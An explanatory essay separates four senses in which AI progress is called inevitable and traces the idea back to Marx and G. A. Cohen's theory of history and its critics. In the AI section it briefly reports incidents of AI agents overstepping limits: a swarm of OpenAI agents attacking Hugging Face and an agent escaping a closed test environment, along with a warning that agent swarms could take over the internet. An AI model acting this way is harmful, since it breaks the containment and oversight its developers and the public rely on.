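# Inevitability claims about AI progress and their effect on the AI race

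## What it means to call AI progress inevitable

Many of the people who build, fund, regulate or oppose artificial intelligence say that nobody can stop its progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. He called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". In his view, others would build it almost as quickly if one company held back, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies did.

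An inevitability claim is a statement that some technology will be developed and that choices cannot prevent it. It becomes an inevitability narrative when people repeat it in public as a reason for or against some course of action. The idea is much older than computing. Karl Marx held that the growth of society's productive forces (its tools, materials, labour power and technical knowledge) drives history, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen later defended a version of that thesis.

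### The labs and the two races

Anthropic is one of the few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named the major Western labs they came from, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines, Meta and Safe Superintelligence.

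AI labs are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people who both call superintelligence inevitable may have quite different machines in mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may outstrip people. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but did not say where the first limit should sit.

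People use "AI race" to mean either a contest between companies or one between states. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was talking about companies when he wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that safety researchers he knew felt their companies were "trapped in a race" (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, 2026). Coxon blames the companies for racing, while the researchers Benton describes think their companies cannot get out of the race.

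The contest between states is mainly between the United States and China. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In his January paragraph, Amodei argues that one lab's restraint would achieve little because companies are competing, and that even restraint by all the democracies would achieve little because states are competing too.

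A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. A pause is a temporary halt.

### Four claims under one word

"Inevitable" can mean at least four things. The weakest is the arrival claim, that someone will eventually build the technology. The pace claim is that someone will build it and nobody can slow its development by much. The form claim is that it will come in one particular shape, such as agents that replace workers. The futility claim is that nothing a given person, company or state does will change the outcome.

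The arrival claim can be true even if the pace claim is false. Suppose some developer is certain to build an AI system this century that can do a bookkeeper's whole job. A strict international cap on the computing power used for training might still delay that system from 2030 to 2040, long enough for a bookkeeper who is 55 in 2030 to finish their career.

Suppose instead that no cap would work and the system will be ready in 2030 regardless. A law could still require a qualified person to sign every set of accounts and answer for the errors, which would give developers good reason to sell a tool for bookkeepers instead of a replacement for them. In that case the form claim is false even though the pace claim is true. Now suppose that the law fails too and the replacement becomes the standard product. The company that sells it still decides how thoroughly to test it before anyone's payroll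 depends on it, and the government still decides whether displaced bookkeepers get any help. The futility claim is therefore false about those outcomes, even if the system's date and form are both fixed.

The futility claim can be true even when the arrival claim is false. If one engineer quits the bookkeeping project, the employer hires another and nothing is delayed. But if every government with a chip industry agreed to forbid the system, it might never be built. Someone who says "my stopping would make no difference" is making a claim about one actor while holding everyone else's conduct fixed, whereas "this cannot be stopped" is a claim about all of them together.

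Amodei's paragraph contains the arrival, pace and futility claims, though he softened the pace claim even at the time. He allowed for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully. He has since given up a good part of the pace claim but kept the arrival claim. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

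He gave two reasons for the change: the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer, and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. These are reasons to want a slowdown more, but they aren't evidence that one has become easier to achieve, which is what the pace claim is about.

### Two readings of "inevitable"

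People use "inevitable" for both a solar eclipse and the Friday evening traffic jam on the road out of a large city. The eclipse will happen whatever anyone does. The traffic jam is almost as easy to predict, but it happens because of what drivers do, and a high enough toll will reduce it.

Calling AI progress inevitable can be a form of fatalism, the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, as an eclipse will. It can also mean that AI will come because investors, engineers and governments will predictably choose to build it, much as traffic results from drivers' predictable choices. The start-up Mechanize, for instance, has argued that discovery and competition make advanced AI inevitable. This argument fits the second meaning because it relies partly on competition, which consists of people's actions.

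Public statements often switch between the two readings. Amodei's remark about the transistor makes AI progress sound like an eclipse, which happens whatever people do, as does his suggestion that powerful AI almost emerges "spontaneously" from data and computation. His other reasons concern how people will behave. AI has enormous economic and military value, so rivals will want it, and there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" to hold them to a promise, though that would change if somebody built one. A 2024 essay by Altman also mixes the two readings. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of how both men write about AGI, points to a passage in which Altman begins with people learning to "melt sand" and ends with computers that can help create better AI. It argues that the passage makes a series of choices look like a natural process. But Altman also wrote that "compute, energy,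 and human will" pave the way, which makes progress depend partly on what people choose to do.

Taken literally, fatalism about AI is hard to defend, because no model exists until people have made the chips, paid for the electricity and run the training. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, is a more serious position. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on scenarios of AI catastrophe, grants that this outlook usefully draws attention to physical and energy limits that will almost certainly bind future systems. It mainly objects that determinists understate how far institutions and interests steer a technology. A determinist can reply that people do make choices, but that the technology's logic settles which ones they will make. Unlike the prediction of an eclipse, that claim is about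 human behaviour, and evidence about behaviour can count against it.

Persuasion, agreement and law can affect AI progress only on the behavioural reading, because they work by changing people's choices. Persuasion changes what people want, or what they think they would gain by building AI. Agreement changes what each party expects of the others, which matters a great deal when the main reason to build is that a rival will. Law changes the consequences of building it. A bill now before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would limit the development of superintelligence.

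The behaviour is still hard to change. Amodei called the situation a trap and wrote that, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest restraints struggle to get through the political system. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman, as quoted by Constantin, said this came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules for that reason. The pause shows that a single lab can hold back briefly, but it is weak evidence about whether the whole industry could do so for years.

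### Forecasts and preferences

A confident forecast differs from an inevitability claim. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) draws a similar distinction between deterministic and probabilistic thinking. She describes determinism as the view that if we do x, then y must follow. She proposes probabilistic thinking instead, in which a new bridge, a law or a course of chemotherapy makes some futures more likely and others less likely but determines none of them.

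An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance of superintelligence by 2050 if governments sign no treaty against it, and a 30% chance if they do. She also thinks there is only a 5% chance of a treaty. Her overall forecast is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 92%. This doesn't mean she thinks superintelligence is coming regardless, because by her own estimate a treaty would cut the chance by about two thirds. An inevitability claim would require the chance with a treaty to be close to 95% as well.

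Some people make forecasts in the hope of preventing what they predict. When Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, he was arguing for measures to prevent it. His January phrase "probably inevitable" is odder because it puts a probability on the claim that the technology is inevitable, rather than on the technology arriving.

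A claim that a machine will inevitably arrive is nearly impossible to refute if it has no date, because a machine that nobody has built by 2100 might still appear by 2200. The period that predictions should cover is one of three questions that Fisher and Severini (2025) single out in *Making AI Inevitable*. The others are whether non-biological intelligence is possible and what path technological development follows. They argue that the big disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily disagreements about the machines.

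Preferences are easier to tell apart from inevitability claims, at least when people state them plainly. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He was saying that the government won't slow AI down, not that it can't, and two weeks earlier he had told reporters that "we can put guardrails". Preferences can also shift quickly. On 20 November, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), though guardrails need not slow AI down.

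Amodei's phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about what is good. He adds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he believes it can be safe. These reasons mainly support "undesirable". He argues for "infeasible" in the earlier January essay. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, a preference that only makes sense if never building it is an option.

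### "The genie is out of the bottle"

The stock phrase "the genie is out of the bottle" usually combines several different claims. William Dally, a senior vice-president at the chip maker NVIDIA, told a US Senate subcommittee that held hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," adding that AI algorithms were widely published and available to all. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, distinguishes his claim from other industry witnesses' suggestion that future developments are also unstoppable.

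As a statement about things already released, Dally's is sound. Nobody can recall a published algorithm or delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But that is a claim about the past, and none of the four claims follows from it. The algorithms in circulation are not the next model. Training that one takes chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, all of which somebody has to supply. Amodei's proposal to hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips assumes exactly this: if published algorithms were enough, export controls would be pointless. (NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has a stake in the answer.)

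The metaphor gives some support to the case against slowing AI down. Published methods let newcomers start close to where the leaders are, which makes a slowdown harder to organise and enforce. How much harder depends on who controls the other ingredients needed to develop AI, which the metaphor doesn't address.

### Is it true, and what does believing it do?

Whether AI progress is inevitable, in any of the four senses, is a separate question from what happens when people believe it is and act accordingly. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen wrote that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences", a line that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that one consequence is that people take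 fewer policies seriously. It applies this argument to several camps, including critics of the industry who come to regard reform as futile.

People inside the labs disagree about both questions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects superintelligence soon. But in November 2026 he complained of a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry that presents it as inevitable, and urged companies to leave the "default path" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He was disputing the claim and also objecting to its effect on the people who accept it.

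These objections need separate evidence. An inevitability claim could be true and still do harm, for instance by discouraging safety work that would have helped, or be false and still direct a great deal of investment. On the behavioural reading, however, the claim's truth and its effects are linked, because what people expect is one cause of what they do. Expecting a race can help cause one, since a lab that believes its rivals will not stop has a reason to keep going too.

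## Marx's productive forces and G. A. Cohen's defence of their primacy

The most fully worked-out argument that people's own choices make technological progress inevitable comes from Marxism. Its best-known sentence is in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Karl Marx's 1847 attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Just before this, he complains that Proudhon has missed that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen. When people acquire new productive forces, they change how they earn a living, and that changes their relations with one another. Without this context, the sentence about mills seems to make a machine the cause of a whole social order.

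Twelve years later Marx gave the idea a general form in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He wrote that people enter into relations of production that are "independent of their will" and that suit the stage their productive forces have reached. Together these relations make up the economic structure of society, on which a "legal and political superstructure" rests. At first the relations help the productive forces to grow, but later the two come into conflict, the relations turn into "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. Marx added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that new relations never replace old ones until the material conditions for them have matured inside the old society.

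### The two terms

As Sayer (1987) pointed out, Marx never properly defines productive forces or relations of production in the 1859 Preface. He had given examples in the earlier book, where he called machinery "merely a productive force" and the modern workshop that uses it a "social production relation". A power loom, then, is a productive force, while the mill owner's control of the loom, the weavers' working day and the finished cloth is a relation of production. If the weavers bought the mill and ran it together, the loom would be the same productive force within different relations.

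Productive forces also include labour power, meaning people's strength, skill and knowledge. In Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), the philosopher Ben Burgis argues that growth in the productive forces is mainly growth in scientific knowledge of how to use nature. On that view, someone who works out a better way to smelt iron has added to the productive forces before anyone builds the furnace.

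G. A. Cohen distinguished types of worker by what they own. A slave owns neither their labour power nor any means of production. A serf owns some of each, because they have rights over a plot of land but must also work for a lord. A wage worker owns all of their labour power and, roughly, no means of production. The qualification allows for a case Cohen discussed, in which a garment worker's employer makes him buy his own sewing machine and bring it to the factory. He is still a wage worker because he can't make a living from the machine without an employer. The classification depends on effective control over a livelihood, which legal title to a tool may not provide.

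### How the claim became orthodox

The Preface became the basis of official doctrine in the Second International, the federation that socialist parties formed in 1889. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, wrote the theoretical part of his party's 1891 programme. Georgi Plekhanov taught the same view of history to the first generation of Russian Marxists. Left Voice, a socialist publication that opposes the doctrine, names Kautsky, Plekhanov and the French socialist Jules Guesde among the doctrine's defenders.

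The Preface suited this purpose because it is short and looks simple. Levine and Wright (1980) argue in *Rationality and Class Struggle* that the parties turned what was hardly more than a sketch of a theory into dogma. The dogma implied that it is folly to try to build socialism anywhere but in the most advanced capitalist countries, because new relations of production cannot arise until the productive forces have developed enough. According to Levine and Wright, every Marxist of the Second International accepted this, even the Bolsheviks, who seized power in backward Russia hoping to set off revolutions elsewhere.

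Marx was sometimes more cautious than his followers. In an 1877 letter about Russia, which Left Voice quotes, he objected to a critic who had turned his sketch of Western European history into a theory of development "imposed by fate on all peoples".

By the 1970s most Marxists in the West outside the Communist parties had dropped the doctrine, often without admitting it. They associated it with the Soviet Union and crude technological determinism. It was therefore a surprise when the analytic philosopher G. A. Cohen defended it.

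### People, scarcity and the Development Thesis

Gerald Allan Cohen (1941–2009) came from a working-class Communist family in Canada and taught philosophy in London. According to a British Academy memoir, he had published one book and a handful of papers when Oxford elected him to a chair in political thought in 1984. The book was *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978), and an expanded edition in 2000 added a new introduction and four chapters. Cohen called his version of Marx "old-fashioned". In it, history is "fundamentally, the growth of human productive power" (quoted in Tomlinson, *Review of G. A. Cohen, Karl Marx's Theory of History*), and forms of society rise and fall as they help or hinder that growth.

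Cohen began with three premises about human beings and their circumstances:

- People are somewhat rational. If they know how to satisfy a pressing want, they tend to do it.
- They live in scarcity. Nature doesn't meet their needs unless they do a great deal of work that they would rather not do.
- They are intelligent enough to find ways of improving their situation.

From these he inferred the Development Thesis, that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history.

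The inference needs all three premises. Suppose a village threshes its grain by hand, and one farmer invents a device that halves the time. Without intelligence, the farmer couldn't have invented it. If grain were so plentiful that nobody had to work for it, the villagers wouldn't need the device. And if they weren't at least somewhat rational, they might see how it would help them and still not use it. If all three premises hold, they will probably use it, and their children will start from there when they look for the next improvement. People are also reluctant to give up such gains. Marx wrote in 1847 that "the main thing" is "not to be deprived of the fruits of civilization", by which he meant the productive forces already acquired.

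G. A. Cohen had to leave capitalism, markets and profit out of his premises. If productive power grew only because capitalists compete, the Development Thesis would be true of only one economic system and could hardly explain how that system arose. In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, a critical essay, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen describes the tendency to growth as "autonomous" because its source lies outside social relations, religion and politics.

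The premises are modest, including the one that people are "somewhat rational". The inference from individuals to societies is less secure. Cohen acknowledged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) notes, that societies do not always do what would be rational for an individual, and his critics emphasised this gap.

### From development to primacy

The Primacy Thesis is that the level of development of the productive forces explains the nature of a society's relations of production. Cohen added, in brackets, "to a far greater extent than vice versa", so he allowed that influence runs both ways.

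Cohen's argument starts from the claim that a given level of productive forces can coexist with only some kinds of relations of production. His example was that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computer technology, because workers educated enough to run the technology would revolt and win. He also matched broad types of society to the size of the surplus, which is what a society produces beyond what its producers need to live. Levine and Wright set out the scheme as follows.

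| Surplus the productive forces can yield | Form of society |
|---|---|
| None | Society without classes |
| Some | Class society before capitalism, such as slavery or serfdom |
| Moderately high | Capitalism |
| Massive | Society after classes, in which producers control the surplus together |

Where there is no surplus, nobody can live off anyone else's work, so there are no classes. A small surplus makes class rule possible, and Cohen thought it also made class rule necessary for further growth. Producers with so little to spare would never freely choose the sacrifices that investment requires, so growth depended on a class that took the surplus from them and used some of it, or let others use it, to improve production. Capitalism needs a larger surplus because capitalists must be able to invest repeatedly. Producers can run things themselves without choosing between hardship and stagnation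 only when the surplus is massive.

Compatibility alone doesn't show that the productive forces have primacy over the relations of production, because each constrains the other. As Cohen wrote, "If high technology rules out slavery, then slavery rules out high technology." His argument also relies on the Development Thesis, the claim that productive forces have an independent tendency to develop. A hermit crab and its shell also limit each other, but the crab tends to grow and the shell doesn't, so the crab changes shells. Likewise, when forces and relations no longer match, the relations will tend to change.

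According to the rest of the argument, the productive forces eventually grow to a level at which the existing relations hold them back, or "fetter" them. Rational people will not put up with this mismatch indefinitely, so they replace the relations with the ones best suited to further development.

As Joshua Cohen explains, G. A. Cohen later held that relations of production fetter the productive forces when the forces do less well than they would under some other relations, and rejected the reading that fettering means stopping growth altogether. The comparative reading makes the theory easier to apply to capitalism, which has seldom stopped developing technology. It also makes fettering harder to detect, since someone has to estimate how well an economy would have done under arrangements that nobody has tried.

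### Functional explanation

Marx's own writings raise an obvious difficulty for the Primacy Thesis. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, he and Friedrich Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie "cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production". In this passage, capitalist relations of production drive the growth of the productive forces, which makes it hard to see how the forces can explain the relations.

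Cohen answered that Marx had been giving functional explanations, which account for something by the effects it tends to have. Biologists do this when they explain a bird's hollow bones by their usefulness in flight. In a later restatement of the theory, Cohen agreed that no event can be explained by its own effects. The explanation is instead a fact that already holds before the bones change. Given how the bird's ancestors lived, lighter bones would make flying easier, and so lighter bones spread.

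The same reasoning applies to an economy. Suppose that the productive forces stand at level L, and that relations of kind R would help them develop further. Cohen claims that the society has relations of kind R because they would have this effect. Both of Marx's statements can then be true. The relations promote the growth of the forces, as the *Manifesto* says, but which relations would do so depends on L, so the level of the forces explains why the society has these relations and not others. Wage labour and large investors might not help the forces develop among people who could barely feed themselves, and if so, the theory implies that such relations would not take hold there.

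Cohen offered what he called a "somewhat naive story" to show how this might happen, which Jacobin reproduces at length. A community of equals lives at subsistence level beside a river. One member suggests building treadmills to lift more water onto the fields. Everybody helps to test them and sees the benefit, but nobody wants to tread, so the community picks treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that they do it badly unless someone supervises them, and plenty of people apply to be supervisors. The community of equals soon becomes one of supervisors, farmers and treaders. The new relations made the irrigation possible, but the community adopted them only because the irrigation required them, so Cohen regarded the change in productive forces as more basic.

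The villagers in this story know what they are doing and agree to it. Few real class societies can have begun that way, so Cohen needed other mechanisms. He called an account of the mechanism behind a functional explanation its "elaboration". His historical example was the replacement of small workshops by factories. Employers might enlarge their workshops because they notice that larger ones produce more cheaply. Or they might enlarge them for all sorts of reasons, and the larger workshops might then survive while the smaller ones fail. This second mechanism resembles natural selection, and it works even if nobody understands why large workshops do better. Both mechanisms can work even if employers only want to get rich and nobody cares about human productive power.

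Cohen also argued that a functional explanation can be justified before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. An atheist living before Darwin could have seen how well animals fit their surroundings and reasonably concluded that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, without knowing how this came about. This argument is sound, but it supports Cohen's theory only if the evidence that economic relations fit the productive forces is as strong as the evidence that birds' bodies suit flight. The political theorist Jon Elster, Cohen's most persistent critic on this point, thought that a social science could not do without the mechanism.

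Cohen extended the pattern to the legal and political superstructure. He argued that its function is to stabilise the economic structure, so a society tends to have the property law that its economic relations need.

### From feudalism to capitalism

Medieval Europe produced a modest surplus. Lords took much of it from serfs whom the law tied to their estates, and in the towns guilds controlled who could practise a craft and how. Productive power grew within these relations until it became practical to make goods on a larger scale, with many workers under one roof. According to Marx, the large workshop's early advantage came less from dividing up the work than from its scale and the needless expenses it saved.

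At that point the relations that had once accommodated growth became fetters on it. Guild rules prohibited large workshops. Serfdom kept potential workers on the land, when the new employers needed people who were, in Marx's phrase, "doubly free", meaning free to work for any employer who would have them and "free" of any other way of making a living. On Cohen's theory, wage labour replaced serfdom and the guilds lost their power because capitalist relations would develop the productive forces further and feudal relations no longer could.

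Marx wrote that "almost everywhere there was a desperate struggle between manufacture and crafts", and that the head of the new workshop was usually a merchant, not an old guildmaster. Its workers included former retainers of feudal lords, who had become vagrants when the lords disbanded their households, and peasants whom landowners had driven off fields to make pasture. Cohen could accept all of this. Lock (1981), in *G.A. Cohen and the crisis of Marxism*, quotes his view that a battle between classes is often the "immediate explanation" of a major social change. But Cohen thought a particular class won because the relations it stood for suited the productive forces better than the ones it was attacking.

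This history also shows why the sentence about the steam-mill needs Cohen's interpretation. Marx dated machinery in the proper sense to the end of the eighteenth century, but he described Dutch workshops operating around 1600. The steam-mill can't have caused relations that were already two centuries old. Cohen's functional reading requires only that wage labour would help the productive forces of 1600 to develop, and they did eventually develop into the steam-mill.

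Other items in Marx's account are more awkward for Cohen. Marx listed American gold and silver, the colonial system and the sea route to the East Indies among the conditions that made manufacture possible. Some of these reflect better ships and navigation, which are productive forces, but they also involved conquest and plunder, which are not. To keep the Primacy Thesis, Cohen has to say that such events affected when and where capitalism appeared, while its productivity explains why it took hold and lasted. That may be right, but the history of a single transition can't establish it, because we can't observe how Europe would have developed without American silver.

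### "Bound, predictably, to do"

Cohen rejected the fatalist view that machines drive history and people merely follow, though his theory is easily mistaken for it. In so far as the socialist revolution is inevitable for Marx, he wrote, it is inevitable not despite what people may do but "because of what men, being rational, are bound, predictably, to do".

Left Voice quotes the sentence in full and reads it as a claim that socialism is inevitable. But Cohen wrote "in so far as" and "for Marx", so he committed himself only to an account of the kind of inevitability at issue, which is that of the Friday traffic jam rather than the eclipse. Burgis adds in Jacobin that such a prediction doesn't require everybody to be equally rational, just as textbook supply and demand curves don't.

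Cohen's version is nonetheless harder to escape than a traffic jam that a toll can reduce, because the Primacy Thesis also raises the question of whether the toll would last. On this view, laws belong to the superstructure, and rational people living in scarcity will sooner or later repeal, evade or overthrow a law that keeps them much poorer than they could be. A determinist of this kind can accept that restrictive laws work while they are in force and still expect them to go eventually. It would be strong evidence against the claim if many societies had knowingly given up large gains in productive power and never reversed the decision.

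### A tendency without a timetable

The Development Thesis says that productive forces tend to develop, not that they always do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A plague or an invasion might set a society back, or a ruling class might block improvements that threatened its position, without refuting Cohen. Tomlinson reads him more strictly. He quotes Cohen's remark that "regression is forbidden" and concludes that in this theory the arrow of history can only point upwards. That goes further than the Development Thesis itself, though the thesis would be of little use to Cohen if obstacles defeated the tendency most of the time.

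The theory also doesn't include dates. Marx writes in the Preface that changes in the economic foundation transform the superstructure "sooner or later", and neither his text nor Cohen's premises limit how long a society can remain fettered. They do provide an order of events, in which the productive forces have to mature before new relations can last. Cohen applied this to the Soviet Union, where revolutionaries had tried to build socialism in a country that was still half feudal in 1917. In the 2000 edition he argued that the Soviet collapse supported historical materialism, because a flourishing socialist economy there would have refuted the theory. The theory would lead one to expect the collapse, but many critics of central planning also expected it, for reasons that have nothing to do with Marx, so it doesn't give much support to Cohen's theory in particular.

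Cohen later narrowed what the theory had to explain. In essays published in 1988, he defended a "restricted" historical materialism, which explains religion, politics and culture only where they affect the economy. Joshua Cohen objects that this could leave events as important as the Reformation unexplained.

Of the four inevitability claims, the arrival claim is the closest to the Development Thesis, but the thesis concerns productive power in general and doesn't single out any machine. People who are somewhat rational, short of what they need and clever enough to do something about it will tend to find ways of producing more with less work. They could do that for centuries with better crops, engines and medicine, and still not build some particular invention. The thesis also doesn't support the pace claim, because it contains no rate of growth.

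## Objections to the primacy of the productive forces

G. A. Cohen argues in a few steps from what individuals want to what whole societies do. His critics, most of them on the left and several of them admirers, attacked almost every step.

### From rational individuals to growing productive power

The Development Thesis rests on people's rationality, their intelligence and the scarcity they live in. Joshua Cohen (1982), in *Book Review of G.A. Cohen, "Marx's Theory of History, A Defence"*, denied that these are enough to make productive power grow. He argued that what a person gains by acting depends on what others do, and that sensible choices by each person can leave everyone poor.

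Imagine ten families who share a silted-up irrigation ditch. Each week that one family spends digging brings every family extra grain worth a fifth of a week's work. If all ten dig for a week, each receives grain worth two weeks' work for one. But a family that digs alone gets back only a fifth of its week's work, and a family that stays at home while the other nine dig gets 1.8 weeks' worth of grain without working. Whatever the others do, each family is better off staying at home this year, so the ditch stays blocked even though all ten families are rational, intelligent and short of grain.

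G. A. Cohen and Will Kymlicka replied in 1988 that material surroundings may force people to deal with one another repeatedly, which can make cooperation rational. The ditch, for example, silts up every year. If the others will stop digging for good once anyone shirks, a family that shirks gains 1.8 weeks' worth of grain once and nothing afterwards, while a family that keeps digging gains one week's worth every year. Digging is then better for any family that values next year's harvest at more than about 44% of this year's.

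Joshua Cohen later conceded that he had overstated his criticism, but he did not accept the reply. Cooperation also depends on repeated dealings of the right kind, a fourth fact that scarcity doesn't guarantee. Nor does scarcity make cooperation the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. In the village, if every family always expects the others to stay at home, staying at home will always be each family's best choice. The original argument would need historical evidence that something in the natural environment has ruled out societies that obstruct progress and will continue to do so.

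Joshua Cohen is right about the logic. G. A. Cohen could still point to the historical record, since societies have seldom lost productive power for long, and he argued that even the decline of Rome did not refute the general claim. But the thesis then becomes a generalisation from history rather than a consequence of human nature, and anyone who extends it into the future has to explain what caused the growth and why that cause will persist.

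### Wanting a change and being able to make it

Suppose productive power does tend to grow until the existing relations of production hold it back. Cohen expected rational people to then replace those relations. Levine and Wright objected that he conflated a class's interest in change with its capacity to bring change about, meaning the organisation, ideas and material resources it can use in a struggle. Relations of production largely determine those capacities. If they do, the productive forces can't have the primacy Cohen gave them.

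Cohen did try to explain how interests produce capacities. He argued that a class that would make production thrive attracts allies from other classes, while a class unsuited to governing tends to lack confidence and to lose power soon after seizing it. He also thought that capitalism's troubles would make workers more militant. Levine and Wright replied that several things divide workers under capitalism, including separate labour markets, racial and ethnic divisions, and a parliamentary system that draws workers' parties away from revolution. New technology can also weaken workers. Better telecommunications and transport let employers spread production across countries and play workforces off against each other, and better weapons make insurrection harder.

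They also asked whose rationality counts. They suggested that most medieval peasants would have preferred a life without lords or technical progress to one with lords and slow progress. The lords needed revenue and equipment for their wars, and had the power to make their needs count. Feudal techniques did improve, but on this account the pressure came from relations of production rather than from a general human wish to escape scarcity.

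Levine and Wright's most extreme case was classical China as Marxists traditionally described it. In that account, the state was centralised, the towns had no independence, merchants joined the existing ruling class, and the peasants lived in scattered communities that could not act together. Nobody could overturn the relations that held production back, so those relations could last indefinitely. Many historians would now reject this picture of a stagnant China, but Levine and Wright made the example conditional on Marx's account, and their argument requires only that such a society be possible.

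Even workers who could overthrow capitalism might decide that the attempt wasn't worth the sacrifice. Cohen acknowledged this, writing that workers are not "helpless dupes of bourgeois ideology" and that they know how large a task socialism is, which is why Marxists expect revolutions only in a crisis. But he had abandoned the economic theory that predicted ever-worsening crises. He complained instead that capitalism uses technical progress to produce more goods when it could give people more leisure: "It brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door." People may resent a wasteful economy for a long time without risking their lives to replace it. Each of them would also benefit from a revolution whether or not they had fought in it. Levine and Wright thought people do join such struggles, often to express anger or solidarity, but saw no reason why fettered productive forces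 should reliably produce those motives.

This objection weakens Cohen's prediction of socialism more than his account of the rise of capitalism, because the merchants and employers who wanted new relations of production were already growing rich under the old ones. Levine and Wright accept that feudal Europe gave this class room to grow. They follow the historian Perry Anderson in attributing this to fragmented political authority, Europe's location, and the relations between town and country.

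### When standing still is the sensible choice

The historian Robert Brenner also challenged the Development Thesis, arguing that property relations determine whether rational producers have any reason to innovate. Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, explains Brenner's idea of "rules of reproduction", that what people own determines what they have to do to make a living.

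A peasant with secure rights to land, a lord, and a tenant who has to bid for a lease are equally rational, but only the tenant is under constant pressure to improve. The peasant's family can feed itself first and sell whatever is left. Specialising in one crop might raise its output, but a bad harvest or a fall in the price could then mean hunger, so growing a little of everything is prudent. Nobody will evict the family for farming less efficiently than its neighbours. A lord who wants more income can often get it more quickly by demanding more from his peasants than by improving their methods. The tenant can lose the farm to a rival who farms better and can therefore offer a higher rent.

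Brenner tested this by comparing parts of Europe after the fourteenth-century Black Death, which killed much of the population and set off struggles between lords and peasants.

| Region | Outcome of the struggle | How people on the land then made a living |
|---|---|---|
| Europe east of the Elbe | Lords imposed a new serfdom | Peasants owed forced labour to their lords |
| France | Peasants kept their rights to the land | Families could live mainly from their own plots |
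| England | Lords could not restore serfdom, but stopped peasants from gaining full ownership | Tenants increasingly had to compete for leases |

English lords were stronger than French lords and weaker than those in the east, and this middling position led to capitalist farming. All three regions had suffered a similar shock, and Brenner explained their different paths by the balance of class power, with little reference to the needs of the productive forces. No one chose capitalism because it would be more productive. In Brenner's account, lords and peasants were defending the positions they already had, and the new system was an unintended result.

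Cohen could accept much of this. In 1988 he argued that productive forces have an independent tendency to develop, because people eventually discard relations that fail to promote growth. He distinguished this from the claim that the forces develop independently of the relations around them, which he did not hold. His view is consistent with English leases giving farmers a reason to innovate when French tenures didn't, as long as the less productive arrangements eventually gave way.

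They did largely give way, but "in the end" covers several centuries, and Cohen still has to explain what removed them. Pressure from more productive neighbours could explain how capitalism spread once it existed somewhere, but not why it first appeared.

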